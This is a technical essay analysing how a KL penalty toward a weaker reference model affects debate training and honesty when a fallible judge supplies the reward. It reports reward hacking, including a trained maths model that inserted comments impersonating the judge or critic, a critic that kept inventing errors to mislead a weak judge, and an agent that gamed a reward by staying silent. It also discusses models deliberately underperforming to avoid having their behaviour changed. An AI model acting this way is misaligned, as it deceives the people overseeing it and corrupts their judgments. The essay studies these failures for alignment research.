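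*SPACeR* (2025) also anchored self-play driving to a pretrained model, but that model was large and had learned from a full dataset of 500,000 scenes, so it was a less clear example of a weak reference. In two-player games, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalised a player for moving away from its current policy. This penalty keeps changes gradual, but it can't preserve a fixed style of play because the reference moves with the player.

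### How far the comparison with debate holds

Results from Diplomacy support one reason for anchoring a debater. Self-play eroded human conventions even when an agent started with them, and a fixed reference preserved them. Honest ways of arguing might need the same protection. Anchoring may also help with Irving and colleagues' worry that debate training might cycle. Bakhtin and colleagues proved that, in a two-player zero-sum game, players who learn with the penalised algorithm settle on a single pair of policies. For the ordinary algorithm, the guarantee covers only the average policy over training. However, the proof is for players that track a probability for every action, not for neural networks, and convergence may be slower when the penalty is small.

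In Diplomacy, though, the reward and the reference mostly favored the same behavior, because an agent that understood human conventions could cooperate with people and score higher. A debater has no such incentive to be honest if the judge believes its lies. DORA's success in two-player Diplomacy also shows that a player can win a purely competitive game without following human conventions.

The number of possible actions also matters. For one-round games between two opponents, Jacob and colleagues proved that neither player could gain more than λ · ln(1/p) by switching to another policy, where p is the probability that the reference gives to its least likely action. If p is one in a thousand and λ is 0.01, the penalty lowers a player's score by at most 0.07 points. But p is tiny if a whole argument counts as one action. If the reference gives each token in a 500-token argument a probability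 of 37%, the limit is at least about 5 points, which is uninformative when the judge awards at most 1.

The game programs' extra strength also came from a different source than a strong debater's would. In the search experiments, the program and its reference shared the same knowledge of the game, and the program played better because it looked ahead. In Diplomacy, it considered only actions to which the imitation network gave a fairly high probability, and these evidently included enough good ones. A strong debater's advantage over an older reference model would come largely from knowledge that the older model lacks, so the debater may need an argument that the reference would almost never produce.

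The ten-move example also applies to debate. Suppose an argument has ten steps, nine of them written just as the honest reference would write them, and the other is a false claim that the reference would make by mistake 5% of the time. Always making that claim also takes 3 nats. Unlike a changed chess move, which wins only if it works on the board, the false step wins if the judge accepts it. A penalty low enough to let the student correct the reference's decisive mistake would therefore also let it add a decisive lie.

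## When a fallible judge supplies the reward

A weak reference can leave a strong model room to become more accurate, but also room to mislead a judge that makes mistakes. The KL penalty depends on how likely the reference was to give a response, whether or not the response is true, so how much the penalty discourages a lie depends on what the reference knows about the question.

### What true and false answers cost

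The table shows the reverse KL, in nats, when a student moves to 90% confidence in either the true or the false answer to a two-answer question.

| Reference | Student 90% sure of the true answer | Student 90% sure of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the true answer | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Evenly split | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 70% on the false answer | 0.79 | 0.12 |

On questions that an honest reference can answer, the penalty is far larger for a lie than for the truth, so it protects honesty. If the reference can only guess, the penalty is the same for both. If its honest answer is wrong, the penalty makes the mistake harder to correct.

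The reference's probabilities also determine how far the judge must overrate the false answer before the student favours it. In the exact solution, this threshold is β times the reference's log-odds of the true answer. If the reference gives the true answer a probability of 70%, the threshold is 0.85β, or about 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 1 when β = 0.1. The next table shows how often the best policy gives the true answer at that β if the judge scores one answer 0.2 points higher than the other.

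| Reference's probability of the true answer | Judge favours the true answer | Judge favours the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 93% |
| 70% | 95% | 24% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 30% | 76% | 5% |

A reference model that favors the right answer withstands the judge's error when it is confident, but not when it is unsure. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the solution as the reference's policy tilted by the reward, and that reward can tilt the policy toward a wrong answer as easily as toward a right one.

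The penalty does limit how often the model can lie. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference. At β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, so a lie that the reference tells 1% of the time stays below 7.4%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so the limit rules out very little. The same limit applies to true answers, and a developer can't raise it for them alone without knowing which answers are true.

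### How far a model can follow a flawed reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model trains on an imperfect reward for a long time. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and its scores counted as the true score. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences and supplied the reward for training. As training continued, the true score rose and then fell, and this formula fitted it well:

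true score = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL(student || starting model)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. By this formula, the true score returns to its starting value when the KL is about 7.4 times what it was at the peak. Better reward models gave higher peaks. The true scores of students with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, so the larger student didn't exploit the reward sooner.

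Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the true score still depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL, it raised the flawed reward model's score but did not measurably improve the true score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

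*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences are used as the true score. A developer still can't use the formula to calculate how much human feedback a given KL requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data but didn't yield an explicit law for it.

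The curve is also hard to apply to a weak reference. In these experiments KL started at zero and grew with training, so it roughly measured how much the model had exploited the reward. A strong model may differ from an older one by hundreds of nats before training starts, mostly because of wording. Gao and colleagues note that some changes increase KL without affecting either score, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a lot.

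### Cheating at almost no cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies a condition under which a KL penalty fails completely. Suppose the reference writes a useless response once in a million attempts, and a fault in the reward gives that response 1,000 points. A student that writes it 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.08 nats. If the reward wrongly gives a million points to a response that the reference writes once in a trillion attempts, the student gains the same 10 points by writing it once in 100,000 attempts, and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. The student otherwise behaves like the reference, so it is no more useful.

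This can continue without limit if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. For any level of reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy then reaches that reward within the limit, though training won't necessarily find it.

A debate judge that awards between 0 and 1 point rules out this failure, because no single response can earn enough to make up for its rarity. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. In one case, they searched automatically for text with an unusually high reward. A student that wrote the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would diverge from the reference by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by less than 0.03 points.

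They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the quality of the best policy without limit. But they think independence fails in practice, and debate gives a particular reason to expect this. A debater that learns to persuade will look for false claims that the judge believes, so the judge's errors will tend to coincide with falsehoods.

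### What an honest record can't rule out

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues examine a reference model trained to imitate a trusted person. Suppose the person never lies but the imitator lies 1% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitator, KL(person || imitator), is about 0.01 nats. A student that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(student || person) is infinite because the student sometimes lies and the person never does. Staying close to an imitator therefore doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates.

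The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. In a situation with no precedent, this imitator still assigns some probability to the person starting to do something simple and new. A student can exploit this to earn nearly the maximum reward. However many actions the student takes, the KL it needs is bounded mainly by the length of the program required to describe the situation and the reward. More training data helps only very slowly, by making simple unprecedented situations rarer.

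No real model is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model that had only been pretrained. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a second copy of Mixtral played the pupil. The agent received more reward when the pupil's replies sounded more positive. The researchers capped the agent's total KL from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation instead of using a penalty.

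With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the pupil counted as neutral and earned half a point. The agent used most of this budget on the first few silences, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the KL per token was lower.

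An older model that has passed many honesty tests poses a similar problem. If it gives 3,000 honest answers in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that it lies less than about once in 1,000 answers. At β = 0.1, training with a judge that gives the lie one point and the honest answer zero could raise a 0.1% rate of lying to 96%.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. If one of those models is correct, a student's KL from this reference is never smaller than its KL from the person. The probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the system asks for human help. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this reference. The reference could also limit accuracy further, because if one plausible model gives a correct answer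 50% and another gives it 1%, the reference gives it 1%.

Despite these problems, they prefer KL to a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under that limit, the best student shifts as much probability as it can to the behaviour with the highest reward, even if the trusted person would never do it. If the KL is finite, the student can't do anything to which the reference gives zero probability.

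### Debate training with and without a reference

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters with a penalty for diverging from a reference model. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on transcripts of earlier debates, then used a variant of DPO to make it more likely to produce speeches that increased the judge's confidence in its side. The reference was an earlier version of the same model, and the penalty's weight, β, was 0.5.

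That β is less strict than it looks, because they multiplied the judge's confidence by 7 before using it as the reward. If we ignore a small extra term in their loss, it is equivalent to a β of about 0.07 on the judge's original 0-to-1 scale.

Judge accuracy rose by 4 points during training, while the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%. After training, the debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story. When the researchers trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge became no more accurate. These results measure the judge's accuracy, not the debaters' honesty, since one debater in every match had to defend the wrong answer. Arnesen and colleagues didn't report varying the reference or β, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

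In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate training with reinforcement learning on maths problems, letting the proposing model choose its own answer. The trained model was in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite. The main text describes the training algorithm only as proprietary and mentions no KL penalty or reference model. The table gives accuracy on problems not in the training data, with each trained model at its peak.

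| Model and source of reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, solving the problems itself | 66.7% |
| Trained model, judge alone | 72.6% |
| Trained model, judge and a critic | 74.7% |
| Trained model, program that checks answers | 77.3% |

With the judge's accuracy as the floor of the PGR scale, the model recovered 56% of the gap without a critic and 76% with one. A strong model can therefore become more accurate than the judge that rewards it, much as students outperformed the supervisors that labelled their data.

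Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. The model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, the judge's reliability held steady. The critic had a word limit of at most 150, because without a limit it won almost every debate by writing at length.

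Reward training removed dishonesty only when it lost debates. In another test, the researchers instructed the proposing model to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to a similar peak. When they told a critic to mislead a deliberately weakened judge, however, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it.

Other recent results are mixed. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an experiment by Wells and colleagues raised accuracy in maths with a weaker judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training, and so without a reference model or penalty. It scored how well judges told correct answers from incorrect ones on coding and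 logic problems. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

This suggests that anchoring the critic to a weak reference, such as an older model, could damage debate itself by removing the advantage over the judge that makes the critic useful. If the critic becomes no better than the judge at finding mistakes, the judge will accept more wrong answers, and the proposing model will learn from the resulting rewards. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

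### A reference model in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues' argument for the safety of debate doesn't rely on a reference model. It assumes that training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its strategy, and that their answers there are mostly correct. Continued training during use is supposed to keep errors rare. The argument covers only settings that can tolerate a few errors.

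A strong penalty would conflict with this argument because it makes debaters forgo rewards. In the maths problem with β = 1, the best policy gives the correct answer, 17, only 23% of the time, so on average it misses 0.77 of the one point available. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that debaters are not passing up large rewards, since a model might do so deliberately to avoid having its behaviour changed. A developer would have to distinguish this deliberate behaviour from the effect of the penalty.

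They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. An honest reference model could counteract systematic errors on questions it can answer, but human judges probably need the least help with those questions because people can check many of the answers themselves.

They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best, to estimate how much reward the trained model should be able to earn. The older model gives the right answer, 17, only 10% of the time, but at least one of 30 attempts would be right 96% of the time. If the trained model did worse than that, a developer would have reason to suspect that it was holding back. This check can reveal a problem without pulling the stronger model toward the older model's mistakes.

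### An ignorant honest model or a knowledgeable doubtful one

Suppose the older model is honest but evenly split on hard questions. A newer model knows more, and the developer is unsure whether it is honest. If it is, it gives the true answer 70%, and if it isn't, it gives the false answer 70%. With q as the probability that it is honest, the average costs of moving to 90% confidence are

true answer: 0.79 − 0.68q

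false answer: 0.12 + 0.68q

With the older model, the truth and lies each carry a penalty of 0.37 nats. The newer model lowers the penalty on the truth only if q is above about 63%, and raises the penalty on lies only if q is above about 37%. Between those values it raises both penalties, so it restricts the student more without clearly favouring the truth.

A developer can't determine q from the weak-label experiments, because scoring students against benchmark labels measures their accuracy, not their honesty. The supervisors made mistakes but had no motive to deceive, and the students gained nothing by misleading anyone. A student that recovered most of the gap in those tests might still lie to a judge that rewarded it for lying.

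An average over questions can also mislead, because a dishonest model is unlikely to lie at random. It may lie mainly where it expects people to believe it, and a judge is likely to make mistakes on the same questions. A newer model that is honest 90% of the time could then reinforce the judge's errors in the other 10% of cases, where the developer most needs a reference model to counteract them.

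The older model wouldn't help much in those cases either. If it is evenly split between the truth and the lie, β is 0.1, and the judge scores the lie 0.2 points higher, the student tells the truth only 12% of the time. The older model helps more when the judge is right. If the judge scores the truth 0.2 points higher, the student tells it 88% of the time with the older model as its reference, but only 7% of the time with a newer one that gives the lie a 99% probability.
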